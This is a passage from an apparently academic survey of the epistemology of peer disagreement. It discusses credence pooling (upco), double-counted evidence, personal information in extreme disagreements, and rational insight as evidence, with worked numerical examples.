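However, upco gives absurd results when the prior is far from 50 percent. Suppose two people each have a credence of 1/6 that a fair die will land on six. Multiplying their odds of 1/5 gives 1/25, or a probability of 1/26. Sharing their credences would make them much more confident that a six won't come up, even though neither has any evidence against it. Dividing this product by the shared prior odds of 1/5 gives 1/5 again, so they stay at 1/6, as they should. Easwaran and colleagues recommend the same correction for friends in Southern California who all know that it is sunny there on 80 percent of days. If one of them reports a credence of 80 percent that Saturday will be sunny, the others learn nothing new about Saturday.

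Another of their examples shows that people also have to apply upco to the right question. An urn contains fair coins and biased coins that land heads two times in three. Two people draw a coin together, and each gets a separate hint about which kind it is. The hints leave each of them 60 percent confident that the coin is biased, and therefore also 60 percent confident that it will land heads. Applying upco to heads would make them 69 percent confident of heads, although no coin in the urn has more than a 67 percent chance of landing heads. Their evidence is about the kind of coin, so they should instead use upco to become 69 percent confident that it is biased, which makes them about 62 percent confident of heads.

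### When a credence carries all of the evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, examine when using upco amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own. In their main example, you and a friend regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. You each toss it 20 times in private, and you get 5 heads while your friend gets 15. If you tell each other how likely you now find each possible bias and then apply upco, you will both have the same credences as someone who saw all 40 tosses and counted 20 heads. Averaging your credences would instead leave you thinking that the coin is probably strongly biased, towards either tails or heads, although the 40 tosses suggest that it is roughly fair.

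This works because the tosses are independent once the bias is given, and because the two of you agree about how likely any series of tosses would be for each possible bias. For example, anyone who thinks that a coin has a 75 percent chance of landing heads should also think that the chance of two heads in a row is about 56 percent.

Your friend may not have started out thinking all the biases were equally likely. If you know her prior, you can divide it out, as Alice and Ben do. Pettigrew and Weisberg think people often supply this information when they say they used to believe one thing and have gradually come to believe another. The evidence behind such a change may be too hard to put into words, but you can tell from the change how strong it was.

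Knowing someone's prior can reverse the meaning of their report. Suppose that Ben had started only 1 percent confident that the painting was genuine, because he thinks the auction house is careless. His figure of 2 percent would then show that the drawing had raised his confidence. If Alice trusts his judgment of the drawing but keeps her own prior of 10 percent, she should *rise* from 50 to about 67 percent when she hears his figure. Ben should rise from 2 to about 16 percent. They would still be far apart after taking full account of each other's evidence, because they disagree about the auction house's record and not about anything private.

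When you don't know the other person's prior, upco mixes it in with your own. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be desirable, because a prior may reflect insight. If a friend's reasoning about a new kind of coin leads her to expect tails before anyone has tossed one, her prior could be the same as if she had seen one toss land tails, and you might give it that much weight. They add that you might also think her prior is worthless, or so much better than yours that you should adopt it.

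### Counting the same evidence twice

The most common objection to rules that use only people's credences is that the sources may not be independent. Suppose that a third expert, Clara, joins Alice and Ben and says that she too is 50 percent confident that the painting is genuine. If she started from the same prior and has studied the canvas, which neither of the others looked at, she has a third independent signal, and the combined credence should rise from 16 percent to about 62. But if she is only repeating what Alice told her, it should stay at 16. Clara reports the same figure in both cases, so nobody can work out the right combined credence from the reported figures alone.

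Discussion can make people's opinions dependent even if they began with independent evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who are each 60 percent confident, consult each other, and rise to 69 percent. A third person, at 80 percent, then hears from both. If she treats their new opinions as independent, she will rise to 95 percent, although the original evidence supports only 90. She could correct for this by giving each of their opinions half weight. Easwaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether any simple formula will work in more complicated cases.

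A result about juries shows how demanding the independence assumption is. If ten jurors are independent and each is 80 percent reliable, their unanimous vote for guilt is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 among equally reliable, independent jurors, because opposing votes cancel out in pairs. Most people find this hard to believe, perhaps partly because they have never encountered such a large group whose members formed their opinions independently.

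People who look at the same evidence may still have independent signals of a kind. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the diners in Christensen's restaurant example see the same bill, but one friend's slip in arithmetic doesn't make a slip by the other any more likely. Each calculation is therefore a separate signal about what the bill implies. (It would be different if both had used the same faulty calculator.)

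Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that people should combine their evidence rather than their credences. In their opening example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30 percent, but Ahmed's estimate is much more resilient, meaning that a few more tosses would hardly change it. Their model adds up both people's observations and subtracts any they share, so that each counts once. It also counts their shared prior only once. Upco is a special case of this model, correct when no evidence overlaps and everyone starts with a uniform prior.

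Overlap can change the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. Suppose two people each watch ten draws from an urn and see five white balls and five blue ones. Ignoring their priors, each estimates that half the balls are white. They then discover that they saw the same five white balls but different blue ones. Between them they have seen five white balls and ten blue ones, so they should both lower their estimate to one third, even though their original estimates agreed.

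They could discover this only by comparing what they saw. Babic and colleagues accept that their method doesn't show how to combine credences when the underlying evidence is unavailable, though it can still serve as a standard for judging which combined credences would be reasonable. People with private evidence are often in that position, because they can't compare their evidence closely enough to find out what they have in common.

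### What philosophers don't have

Alice and Ben know what fraction of paintings are genuine, but nobody knows what fraction of claims like incompatibilism are true, or which claims are similar enough to count. If Peter is 90 percent confident in incompatibilism, David is 20 percent confident, and their signals are independent, what they should conclude depends heavily on the prior.

| Common prior | Effect of Peter's signal on the odds | Effect of David's signal on the odds | Combined credence |
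|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | multiplied by 36 | none | 90% |
| 50% | multiplied by 9 | divided by 4 | 69% |
| 90% | none | divided by 36 | 20% |

With a prior of 20 percent, David has no evidence of his own and Peter is right to stand firm, but with a prior of 90 percent David should stand firm. Either man could therefore justify ignoring the other by choosing a suitable prior, but he would be assuming what he was trying to show unless he had a reason for that prior that didn't depend on his view of free will.

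The combined credence depends on how we list the options when we set the prior. If we list only compatibilism and incompatibilism and give each a prior of 50 percent, the combined credence is 69 percent. But there are two kinds of incompatibilist, those who think we have free will and those who think we don't. If we give these two views and compatibilism a third each, the prior for incompatibilism becomes two thirds, and the combined credence drops to 53 percent.

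The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people differ only because they have had different information, so they would all share a prior if we went back far enough. Dietrich doubts this, and notes that people couldn't recall such a prior anyway. He suggests the more practical option of starting from what each person would believe on the shared evidence alone. If people disagree about that too, they could give each person's answer equal weight, since nobody has extra information at that stage. Suppose the published arguments alone would make Peter 60 percent confident in incompatibilism and David 40 percent. They could start from 50 percent and then combine their private signals, which would again take them to 69 percent.

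This is an attractive compromise between conciliating about the arguments and respecting private evidence, but Peter would have to know how confident he would be without his intuition. If his intuition is an impression of how strong the arguments are, he may be unable to separate it from his assessment of the arguments.

Peter and David also don't know how reliable their signals are. Unlike the bias of a coin, which determines how likely each series of tosses is, the truth of incompatibilism wouldn't determine how likely Peter was to find it intuitive. Suppose David thinks there is an even chance that Peter's intuitions are excellent, so that he finds 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones intuitive, and an even chance that they are worthless, so that he finds half of each intuitive. Peter's report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3, instead of 9. Peter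 has no better information about his own intuitions than David has, so he should discount them just as much, and David's by the same amount, which weakens both men's evidence without favouring either of them.

Overlap is a particular danger when people count their allies. Peter may feel more secure because many other philosophers share his intuition. But if they all got it from the same few thought experiments or teachers, they may be more like Clara repeating Alice's opinion than like additional experts. David's allies may be no more independent than Peter's. Since none of them can say exactly what their intuitions rest on, it is hard to tell how many separate signals each side has.

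## Knowledge of one's own state in ordinary and extreme disagreements

Personal information is what a person knows about their own present state. Like knowledge of one's own pain, it is private evidence. People usually know whether they are joking, how much they have drunk and whether they feel dizzy, whereas nobody knows how often intuitions about free will are right. Personal information does not bear directly on what the diners in Christensen's restaurant owe, but it can affect which of them is more likely to have got the answer wrong.

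### A share larger than the bill

In an extreme version of Christensen's restaurant example, you calculate that each of the five shares is $43, which fits a bill of about $179 plus the tip. Your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole table owes. Christensen thinks you can keep almost all of your confidence, allowing only for very remote possibilities, such as that somebody quietly ordered an extremely expensive bottle of wine and you also misread the total.

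This verdict looks like a problem for conciliationists. The natural reason for standing firm is that $450 can't be right because it is more than the bill. But that is part of your reasoning about the disputed question, so the independence principle forbids you to use it in judging your friend.

High initial confidence is not enough to justify keeping your belief when a peer disagrees. Christensen describes a million-ticket lottery in which each ticket carries three six-digit numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket in your head, compare the result with the winning number in the newspaper, and remain about 99.9999 percent confident that she has lost. Then she adds them herself and says she has won. If you can rule out a joke, your confidence should fall a long way, because you are as likely as she is to have added wrongly.

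Christensen's first explanation of the difference is that in the restaurant you have made a common-sense check, the kind that teachers recommend to children. You have compared the share with the total. This check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have good reason to think your friend hasn't made it. Your ground for favouring yourself is therefore a fact about your method. A strong feeling of certainty wouldn't be enough, as Christensen shows with two people who can "see" at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but not infallible. If they disagree, each should become less confident, even though the answer still seems plain to both. (John Pittard explains the $450 case differently, by appealing to your insight into why the answer is impossible.)

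But suppose your friend looks at the total, agrees that it is $179, and still insists that each of you owes $450. You seem to have even more reason to stand firm, though you can no longer say that she forgot to compare the two figures.

### High confidence plus personal information

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, offers an account that covers this case. She argues that the force of disagreement with a peer depends on how much justified confidence you had beforehand and on what you know about your own situation. If your justified confidence was very high, and you know things about your own state that you don't know about your opponent's, you may conclude that something is wrong with your opponent and stop treating her as a peer. In a later chapter with the same title, Lackey adds that people are never justified in standing firm merely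 because a belief is their own, so she isn't relying on a general right to trust oneself.

One of Lackey's examples, which Besong quotes in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, concerns a Chicago restaurant called My Thai. A woman tells her neighbour Jack that she is on her way to My Thai on Michigan Avenue, and he replies that it is on State Street. They moved into their building on the same weekend fifteen years ago, and both eat at My Thai. Lackey thinks the woman may keep her belief. The woman remembers the place very well and knows that she isn't exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but she doesn't know all of this about Jack.

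Lackey concludes that cases like these refute the independence principle. The woman had no reason to doubt Jack until he said "State Street", and it seems she can count this against him only because she is so sure the answer is Michigan Avenue.

### Standing firm without using the disputed sum

In his later paper, Christensen accepts that people may stand firm in extreme cases, and he borrows Lackey's idea of personal information to explain why. But he thinks this explanation leaves the independence principle intact.

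He imagines that you work out your share with pencil and paper, check it, and then repeat the calculation several times on a reliable calculator. You get $43 every time. Your friend, whom you have watched writing and pressing buttons, says she kept getting $45. Two people this careful rarely get different answers, so something odd has probably happened. One of you may be joking, or lying as part of a psychology experiment. One of you may be drunk or having a psychotic episode, and only appearing to check.

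You can rule out most of these possibilities for yourself. You know that you aren't joking, and most conditions that badly distort reasoning come with warning signs, such as dizziness or a memory of having taken a drug. You can't rule them out nearly as firmly for your friend, so one of them is more likely to be true of her than of you.

This argument doesn't depend on the figure of $43. Before the bill arrived, you could have reasoned that if the two of you checked carefully and still disagreed, the cause would probably be something you would notice if it affected you, but not if it affected her. You are relying only on facts about your reasoning, as the independence principle allows.

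When you and a peer each do a sum once in your heads and disagree, you know as much about your own state as you would in an extreme disagreement, but it barely helps. Sober, sincere people often make slips in mental arithmetic without noticing, so a slip is by far the most likely explanation for the disagreement, and you can't rule out that it was yours. On Christensen's account, high confidence matters because it usually goes with a method so reliable that everyday mistakes become an unlikely explanation, not because it entitles you to prefer your own answer.

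Personal information can also favour the other side. If you know you hardly slept last night, you have a reason to trust your friend's answer over your own, and she may not know how little you slept.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that your friend is joking or delirious. The chance was the same for you, but after examining your own state you put it at 0.0001. It isn't zero, because some delirious people feel fine. Let $s$ be the chance that either of you makes an ordinary slip leading to the kind of answer in question, and assume that a joke or delirium would lead to such an answer too. If exactly one of you is at fault, the probability that it is your friend is approximately

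$$\frac{s+0.001}{(s+0.001)+(s+0.0001)}.$$

| Disagreement | Chance of an ordinary slip, each | Probability that your friend is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| $43 against $45, after one sum in the head | 0.02 | 51% |
| $43 against $450, after both have compared the share with the total | 0.00001 | 90% |

Your information about your own state is equally good in ordinary and extreme disagreements. It makes little difference in an ordinary disagreement because a slip is much more likely than the problems it helps you rule out. It matters more in an extreme disagreement because the check catches almost all ordinary slips, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from conditions that you can largely rule out for yourself.

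The more often people misremember something, the less knowing one's own state helps in a disagreement about it. If people misremember the street of a favourite restaurant one time in 2,000, the formula gives about a 71 percent chance that Jack is at fault. Lackey's Chicagoan would then have some reason to prefer her own memory, but not enough to stay as confident as she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two siblings who disagree about which room the piano stood in when they were children. People misremember such things so often that being sober gives neither sibling much of an advantage.

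### When the friend runs the same sum

Your friend can do the same calculation from her side and conclude there is a 90 percent chance that *you* are at fault. Someone at the next table, who knows nothing about either of you, should stay at 50 percent. This looks like the problem with letting both sides dismiss each other's insights.

However, people who are joking know that they are, and this makes a difference. Imagine a million dinners at which both diners compare the share with the total. On the figures above, about 2,020 end in an extreme disagreement. In 1,800 of them, one diner knows that she is joking or can tell that she is unwell, so only the other can honestly claim to have found nothing wrong with himself, and he is right. In the remaining 220, both diners honestly find nothing wrong, and one of them is mistaken. Altogether, 2,240 people can honestly use the calculation to favour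 their own answer, and 2,020 of them (90 percent) are right.

Both sides can therefore recite the same argument without undermining it. A joker who recites it is just continuing the joke. The bystander's 50 percent isn't a problem either, because she lacks evidence that you have. If she could examine your state of mind as you can, but not your friend's, she would also move to 90 percent.

The 220 dinners at which both people are honest are more troubling. Those diners are also 90 percent confident, but only half of them are right. You can't tell by introspection that you are at one of these dinners. But if you learned for certain that your friend was sincere and felt perfectly well, you would know you were at one, and your confidence should drop to 50 percent. Your advantage lasts only while your friend's state is hidden from you. Asking her may not reveal her state because, as Christensen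 points out, a friend who was joking would also assure you with a straight face that she was serious. It would be much harder to believe she was joking if she refused to pay less than $450 and still insisted on that figure the next morning.

### Does the view make people dogmatic?

Besong objects that Lackey's view, read straightforwardly, makes well-supported beliefs almost immune to disagreement. As Lackey herself says, people nearly always know more about their own state than about their opponent's. If high justified confidence and this extra knowledge are always enough to justify standing firm, a person who starts with such confidence will hardly ever have to give way to a peer.

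Besong tests Lackey's view with a story adapted from the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat. He is sure that it is Tom Grabit, whom he has often seen in class, and when he calls out Tom's name, the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence says it wasn't Tom. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin, who, for all Terence knows, may have been in the library. Keith surely ought to become less confident. But Lackey's view seems to allow him to stay as confident as before, because his belief was very well justified and he knows more about his own clear-headedness than about Terence's.

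Lackey might reply that Terence has better evidence, so the two men are not peers. Besong doubts this because Keith saw the thief, whereas Terence has only Tom's word, and Tom might well have invented a conference and a twin if he was planning to steal a book.

She might say instead that her view concerns only the fact of disagreement, and that Keith should change his mind because of the new evidence about the twin. Besong answers that she means her view to cover everyday disputes, in which people know different things. Besides, if Keith is entitled to conclude that something is wrong with Terence, he also has reason to distrust what Terence tells him about the twin.

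Another possible reply is to protect a belief only when the opponent's evidence, if true, wouldn't undermine it. This would handle Keith's case, but it would also require the careful diner to give way, because if her friend had correctly worked out $45 on a calculator, her own answer of $43 would be wrong.

Bergmann holds the weaker view that personal information protects a belief only if the most rational response in the circumstances is to think the other person mistaken. Besong finds this more plausible but complains that Bergmann doesn't say when the condition holds. Christensen's account suggests that it holds when the most likely explanations of the disagreement are ones you can rule out for yourself but not for your opponent. Keith, for example, can't rule out an identical twin by noticing that he is sober.

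Besong suspects that a version of Lackey's view that respected the independence principle would do much less to let people stand firm. It would, but the lottery example suggests that the original view was too permissive. In that example, you should become much less confident that your friend's ticket has lost when she gets a different sum, even though your confidence was extremely high and fully justified and you know more about your own alertness than about hers.

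### What introspection misses

Diego Machuca defends a sceptical position in his book *Disagreement* (2024), and his objections challenge personal information itself. One objection concerns another of Lackey's examples, in which you see a friend at the lunch table and your roommate says that nobody is there. In the example, someone has secretly given your roommate a drug that makes him hallucinate without noticeable signs. Lackey grants that his belief is as reasonable as yours from his own point of view, but says that yours is better justified because you really are seeing your friend. Machuca replies that you might be the one who took the drug, and asks what is so special about you if your opponent can be wrong despite relying on personal information.

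You and your roommate are equally likely to be affected by an undetectable drug, and in the illustration that risk is part of the 0.0001 that remains after you have examined yourself. But you have ruled out that you are joking or detectably ill, and you haven't ruled this out for your roommate. That favours you without making you special. Machuca's objection is decisive only if you also know that your roommate has honestly ruled out the same things about himself.

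Machuca also doubts that people are good at introspection. He cites Schwitzgebel, who argues that we don't even know whether we dream in colour. If introspection lowered your risk of joking or delirium only from 0.001 to 0.0005, the 90 percent in the extreme case would fall to about 66 percent. However, people can describe their dreams very badly and still know whether they are joking. Delirium and delusion support Machuca's doubt better, since people with them often don't realize it.

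His strongest objection is that bias can distort a person's judgement without her noticing. He describes an experiment by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler in which observers judged how biased other people were, some with access to those people's reports of what they had been thinking. Most observers with access accepted the reports as faithful, yet they still rated the people as more biased than the people rated themselves. Their ratings were also about the same as those of observers without the reports. We seem to give other people's introspection little weight as evidence about their biases, while relying heavily on our own. The experiment doesn't show which ratings were accurate. But if an honest report of someone's thoughts is poor evidence that she is unbiased, it is hard to see why having those thoughts should reassure her much.

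In an older experiment on one of van Inwagen's examples, whether capital punishment deters crime, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents the same mixed and inconclusive evidence. According to Machuca, both groups took the evidence for their own view at face value and criticized the evidence against it, and they ended up further apart. Dozens of later studies have found the same on subjects such as gun control. A participant who asked herself whether she was sober, alert and honest could have truthfully answered yes and gone on misjudging the evidence.

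Machuca discusses Thomas Kelly's reply that this research doesn't show that everyone is equally biased. Some people judge the evidence more accurately than others, and they may also be better at recognizing who is biased. Kelly is right that the research is compatible with such differences. But to break the symmetry with an opponent, a person needs a reason to think that she is less biased than her opponent, and introspection isn't a good way to find one.

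Finally, Machuca points out that people know little about their opponents. Lackey thinks this ignorance is part of what allows someone to suspect that her opponent is tired or ill. But the opponent may also have better evidence or more ability, or may have thought about the question more carefully. At the restaurant you can set these possibilities aside, because you and your friend have the same bill and equally good track records. Someone arguing about religion often can't, and if she doesn't know what experiences her opponent has had or how well he has assessed them, she has as much reason to be cautious as to suspect him.

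### Disputes that last for years

Philosophers and political opponents can disagree for decades while remaining sober and sincere. Suppose that Peter and David, who have opposite intuitions about free will, each have a 30 percent chance of having gone wrong through bias or a subtle mistake. If we put $s = 0.3$ into the formula and keep the other figures the same, Peter can be only about 50.1 percent confident that David is the one at fault.

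Even this tiny advantage disappears over time. A drunk person is sober by the next morning, and few people would keep up a joke through years of correspondence. Van Inwagen had ample evidence that Lewis was serious and clear-headed, and Lewis had the same evidence about him. Their disagreement was like the 220 dinners where both diners are honest, except that van Inwagen and Lewis knew they were in that kind of case.

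Some personal information stays relevant for longer. An economist may know that nobody is paying her to defend a policy but be unsure whether the same is true of her opponent. This could give her a modest advantage, at least until he discloses who pays him. But she is much less able to tell whether ambition or loyalty to her old teachers has influenced her, and such influences are probably more common than secret payments.

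Christensen warns against drawing conclusions about controversial questions from extreme cases. People virtually never disagree about whether 2 + 2 is 4 or whether someone is sitting at their table, so when they do, a strange explanation is likely. Competent people disagree about free will all the time, which shows that some of them can be wrong without anyone being drunk, delirious or joking.

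## Intuitions and rational insight as evidence

Being sober and sincere gives Peter almost no advantage over David. If Peter is entitled to keep believing that freedom requires indeterminism, it has to be because of the intuition itself.

### How things seem

Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the view that if a claim seems true to someone, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim or to distrust the way it seems. On this view, if it seems to you that a lamp is on, that you had toast this morning, and that nothing can be red and green all over at once, you may believe all three without first proving that your eyes, memory and intellect are reliable. Huemer argues that critics of the view undermine themselves, because people base nearly all their beliefs on how things seem to them. If seemings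 justified nothing, the critics' belief that seemings justify nothing would be unjustified too.

The view may be too generous. A father's daughter might seem to him to be the best violinist in the orchestra only because he is proud of her. Huemer can reply that the father has a defeater, since he knows that pride biases parents. It is less clear what to say about a father who has never noticed that pride affects people's judgement.

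Even if Huemer is right, his principle doesn't determine how much justification Peter has left after talking to David. Matheson (2020), in *Debating the Significance of Disagreement*, points out that someone who doubts the existence of the external world shows only that we could be mistaken, while a peer who disagrees gives us a reason to think that we are, because somebody has in fact made a mistake. So phenomenal conservatism may explain why Peter was justified before the conversation, but afterwards he has a possible defeater.

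Gideon Rosen, who stands by his conviction that cruelty is wrong, would say that Peter has some left. As long as the claim still seems obvious to him, he has "the reason provided by the seeming". Rosen adds that people to whom the claim doesn't seem obvious may be fully justified in rejecting it. Feldman, who quotes this passage, replies that a conviction that survives such a meeting looks more like a sign of stubbornness. (Ralph Wedgwood defends a basic trust in one's own intuitions on different grounds.)

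How strongly an intuition's survival supports it depends on how often mistaken intuitions also survive. Some illusions persist, as when two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Suppose that 95 percent of accurate intuitions survive a long discussion with a capable opponent, but only half of mistaken ones do. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and should raise a credence of 0.5 that the intuition is accurate to about 0.66. If 90 percent of mistaken intuitions survive, the credence should rise only to about 0.51.

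Either way, David's intuition has survived the same discussion, so Peter has no advantage over him. But if David admitted that his own intuition had faded while Peter's had not, that would be some evidence for incompatibilism, and David could appreciate it as well as Peter could.

### Counting the arguments twice

Some philosophers have no separate intuition about free will, only the sense, which Feldman discusses, that the arguments on balance favour one view. This sense probably adds nothing to the arguments.

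In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly notes that when people list their reasons for a belief, they don't include the fact that they hold it. If someone came to doubt her arguments, she wouldn't treat the fact that they had convinced her as a reason to stay convinced. Kelly asks whether *other people* should count her belief as further evidence once they have all her arguments. The arguments may screen off her belief, just as a court that has an original document doesn't need a transcript.

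The same worry applies to a person's use of her own verdict. Suppose the arguments Peter has read should raise his confidence in incompatibilism from 50 to 75 percent, a likelihood ratio of 3. If he then multiplies his odds by 3 again because the arguments seem to favour it so strongly, he counts them twice and ends up at 90 percent.

Some intuitions are not verdicts on arguments. In Conee's example, Smith has an intuition that any things make up a further thing, and she has no arguments for it to summarize. Likewise, it may seem to a philosopher that a man who couldn't have acted otherwise isn't to blame for what he did. Her arguments can start from this intuition, and she may count it as evidence once. But if she has already used it as a premise, she shouldn't count it again after weighing the argument.

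A general sense of where the arguments point can also stand in for arguments that a person has forgotten, as it does for the historian who has read about a war for thirty years. It can't do this for someone who still has the arguments in mind, because her sense is only her assessment of how good they are. What matters then is whether that assessment is correct.

### Kelly on the force of the evidence

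In the same 2005 paper, Kelly argues that judging the evidence correctly can itself break the symmetry between peers. Two chess players of equal skill don't always draw, since one may play better on the day. Similarly, someone can think she has weighed the evidence better than her peer on this occasion without thinking she is the better judge. If she really has weighed it better, Kelly sees no reason for her to change her mind.

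Kelly later moderated this position with an example. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognizes the proof as valid. A colleague examines it carefully and says it is unsound. Other colleagues independently say the same, until she is the only one who believes in the proof. Kelly thinks it would then be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. If her profession's unanimous verdict should lower her confidence, one colleague's verdict should lower it slightly. But she still has a proof, and it still matters alongside people's reactions to it.

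Kelly calls the resulting position the Total Evidence View. What someone should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and what she and her peers made of it. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one peer correctly arrives at 0.2 while the other arrives at 0.8, he thinks both should end up above 0.2 but below 0.5. The more peers who judged independently, the more their opinions count, and enough of them can make the original evidence almost irrelevant.

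Kelly's best argument against letting peers' opinions alone determine what is reasonable to believe involves two people who overestimate the same evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, the equal weight view implies that 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both. Yet they have only told each other their mistaken credences, and neither has given any support for the claim. A defender of equal weight could reply that each has learned that a competent judge finds the evidence strong, which is some reason for confidence. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the weakness of the evidence should stop mattering when they both still have that evidence.

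Kelly's explanation of why the better judge should change their view at all is less convincing. He says two opposing verdicts increase the share of the evidence that favours agnosticism. But equally strong evidence on opposite sides normally cancels, as the two detectives' files did, leaving the remaining evidence as strong as before. The mathematician's case suggests a better explanation. She can't be completely sure that she has read her evidence correctly, and her colleague's reaction makes it more likely that she has misread it.

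Kelly describes people who share all their evidence, but his view can be extended to private insight. If van Inwagen really sees that one proposition entails another, he has something like a proof that he can't write down, and it might still support his belief even though Lewis doesn't see the entailment. Kelly grants that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, but he denies that the two must therefore justify beliefs equally well. However, a mathematician can break her proof into smaller and smaller steps until her colleagues either accept it or show her the gap, and van Inwagen can't test his insight this way if it is incommunicable.

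### Pittard on clear and dim insight

Pittard agrees with Kelly that good reasoning can justify someone in favouring her own side, but he adds that she must be able to discern its merits. *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight* (Bogardus and Burton 2023) sets out the theory from Pittard's book *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*. Pittard holds that a person can be justified in confidently believing a claim because she has rational insight into its truth, its probability, or the force of an argument for it. He describes such justification as partisan because it doesn't depend on neutral grounds for thinking that she is the more reliable judge.

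So he opposes the independence principle. He thinks the restaurant example doesn't support it, because ordinary probability already gives the right answer. Suppose only $43 and $45 are possible shares, you are 95 percent confident of $43, and your friend gets such sums right 95 percent of the time. She is 19 times as likely to say "$45" if that is the right answer than if it isn't, so when she says it, your confidence in $43 falls to exactly 50 percent, without your having to set aside your own reasoning.

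Once you have finished a sum in your head, you can't use your reasoning to resist revising your answer when a friend gets a different one because, Pittard says, you can no longer discern what made that reasoning good. Your friend can match what you can still discern, such as your feeling of having been careful. But if she says that each share of a bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, you can see right then that a share can't be larger than the bill.

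Pittard's notion of insight is broader than the genuine insight discussed so far. A person can have insight into considerations that strongly support a claim even if the claim is false. She may also misdescribe what she has grasped, or be unable to put it into words, so van Inwagen's incommunicable insight could qualify. Because insights of this broader kind don't guarantee truth, they are weaker evidence, and the rule that nobody can be more confident of having a genuine insight than of the claim itself doesn't apply to them.

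### Mary and the five religions

Pittard illustrates his theory with a believer named Mary, who lives in a world with only five religious outlooks, at most one of which can be true. Mary has moderately clear insight into considerations that favour her own outlook. The insight is genuine, but not clear enough for her to rule out having no insight at all. Before she knows what anyone else thinks, her credence in her outlook is 0.8.

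She then learns that one of two things is true. Either almost everyone agrees with her, or opinion is evenly divided among the five outlooks. If opinion is divided, it may be that one group has members with real insight into the merits of their view, or that no group does. Pittard imagines that she distributes her credence like this:

| Possibility | Mary's outlook is true | Another outlook is true | Total |
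|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on Mary's outlook | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement, and one group has insight | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement, and no group has insight | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Mary divides the 0.10 for the bottom possibility equally among the five outlooks, so her own gets 0.02. But she gives her own view 0.16 of the 0.20 for the possibility that one group has insight, because her insight makes it more likely that hers is that group.

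Mary now discovers that opinion is divided, which rules out consensus. The remaining possibilities have a total probability of 0.30, of which 0.18 favours her outlook, so her new credence is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6. If she had been strictly impartial throughout, she would have given her outlook 0.04 of the 0.20 and ended at 0.06/0.30, or 0.2.

So Mary gives up a good deal of confidence but still thinks she is probably right. Pittard says that no general principle determines how likely she should think each possibility, and the answer is sensitive to her choices. Let $q$ be the probability, once she knows about the disagreement, that some group has insight, and let $a$ be her credence in her own outlook if one does. Her final credence is

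$$qa+\frac{1-q}{5}.$$

In Pittard's example, $q$ is two thirds and $a$ is 0.8. If Mary thought religious insight much rarer and set $q$ at 0.2, her credence would be 0.32. As long as $q$ is above zero and $a$ is above 0.2, her credence ends up above 0.2, but perhaps not by enough to count as religious belief.

Most of the argument is therefore about $a$. An impartial person would start it at a fifth. To raise it to 0.8, Mary needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of her own outlook. If her only evidence were the experience of seeming to have an insight, it might conceivably be that strong. But if she then met members of the other four groups who reported equally clear experiences, each supporting a different outlook, the five experiences would cancel out and $a$ would return to a fifth.

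Pittard has to say that Mary's evidence is better than this because she has an insight and not just an experience like one. According to *Explaining Rationalist Weak Conciliationism*, he thinks that people have partisan justification if and only if they have rational insight into the claim. If one member of each group followed Mary's reasoning, all five would be 60 percent confident, although at most one could be right. Pittard's theory avoids the awkward result that all five are entitled to that confidence, because it denies this to those without insight.

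Matheson objects that people usually can't tell whether they are having a real insight or only an apparent one. He compares this to memory: someone who correctly remembers locking the door is aware of various details, but she can't inspect the memory's correctness as she can those details. Pittard can't answer that Mary, who has the insight, is better placed in a way she is unable to detect, because he accepts that a person's reasons must be accessible from her own perspective. In Matheson's view, Mary therefore needs an undefeated reason to think that she, and not her opponent, is having the insight, and having it doesn't give her that reason.

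### A horse race seen two ways

Bogardus and Burton use Elga's horse race to press a similar worry. Suppose you saw Horse A win by a nose, but it looked to your equally sharp-eyed friend Beth as if Horse B did. They think you should give Beth's report the same weight as your own, even if Horse A did win and you saw it happen in good light. Pittard agrees, and Kelly also thinks two spectators in this position should suspend judgement.

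Bogardus and Burton then ask what it takes for the merits of someone's reasoning to be discernible to her. If being aware of her insight is enough, the diner who correctly worked out $43 may favour her own answer, because she is aware of her good reasoning. Pittard doesn't want that result. If she has to be *certain* that the insight is genuine, the diner must give way, as Pittard thinks she should. But Mary must then give way too, because Pittard describes her as unable to rule out that she has no insight at all.

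Pittard could reject the claim that the diner is still aware of her good reasoning. Most people who do a sum in their heads remember the answer but little of the working, whereas Mary may still be thinking about the considerations that impress her. But if the diner and her friend both went over their working again, slowly, and still got $43 and $45, her reasoning would be as present to her mind as Mary's is, and it isn't obvious that she could then disregard her friend. Feldman's example of the dean raises the same difficulty, because the man at the window is looking at the dean at that moment and Feldman still thinks he should suspend judgement.

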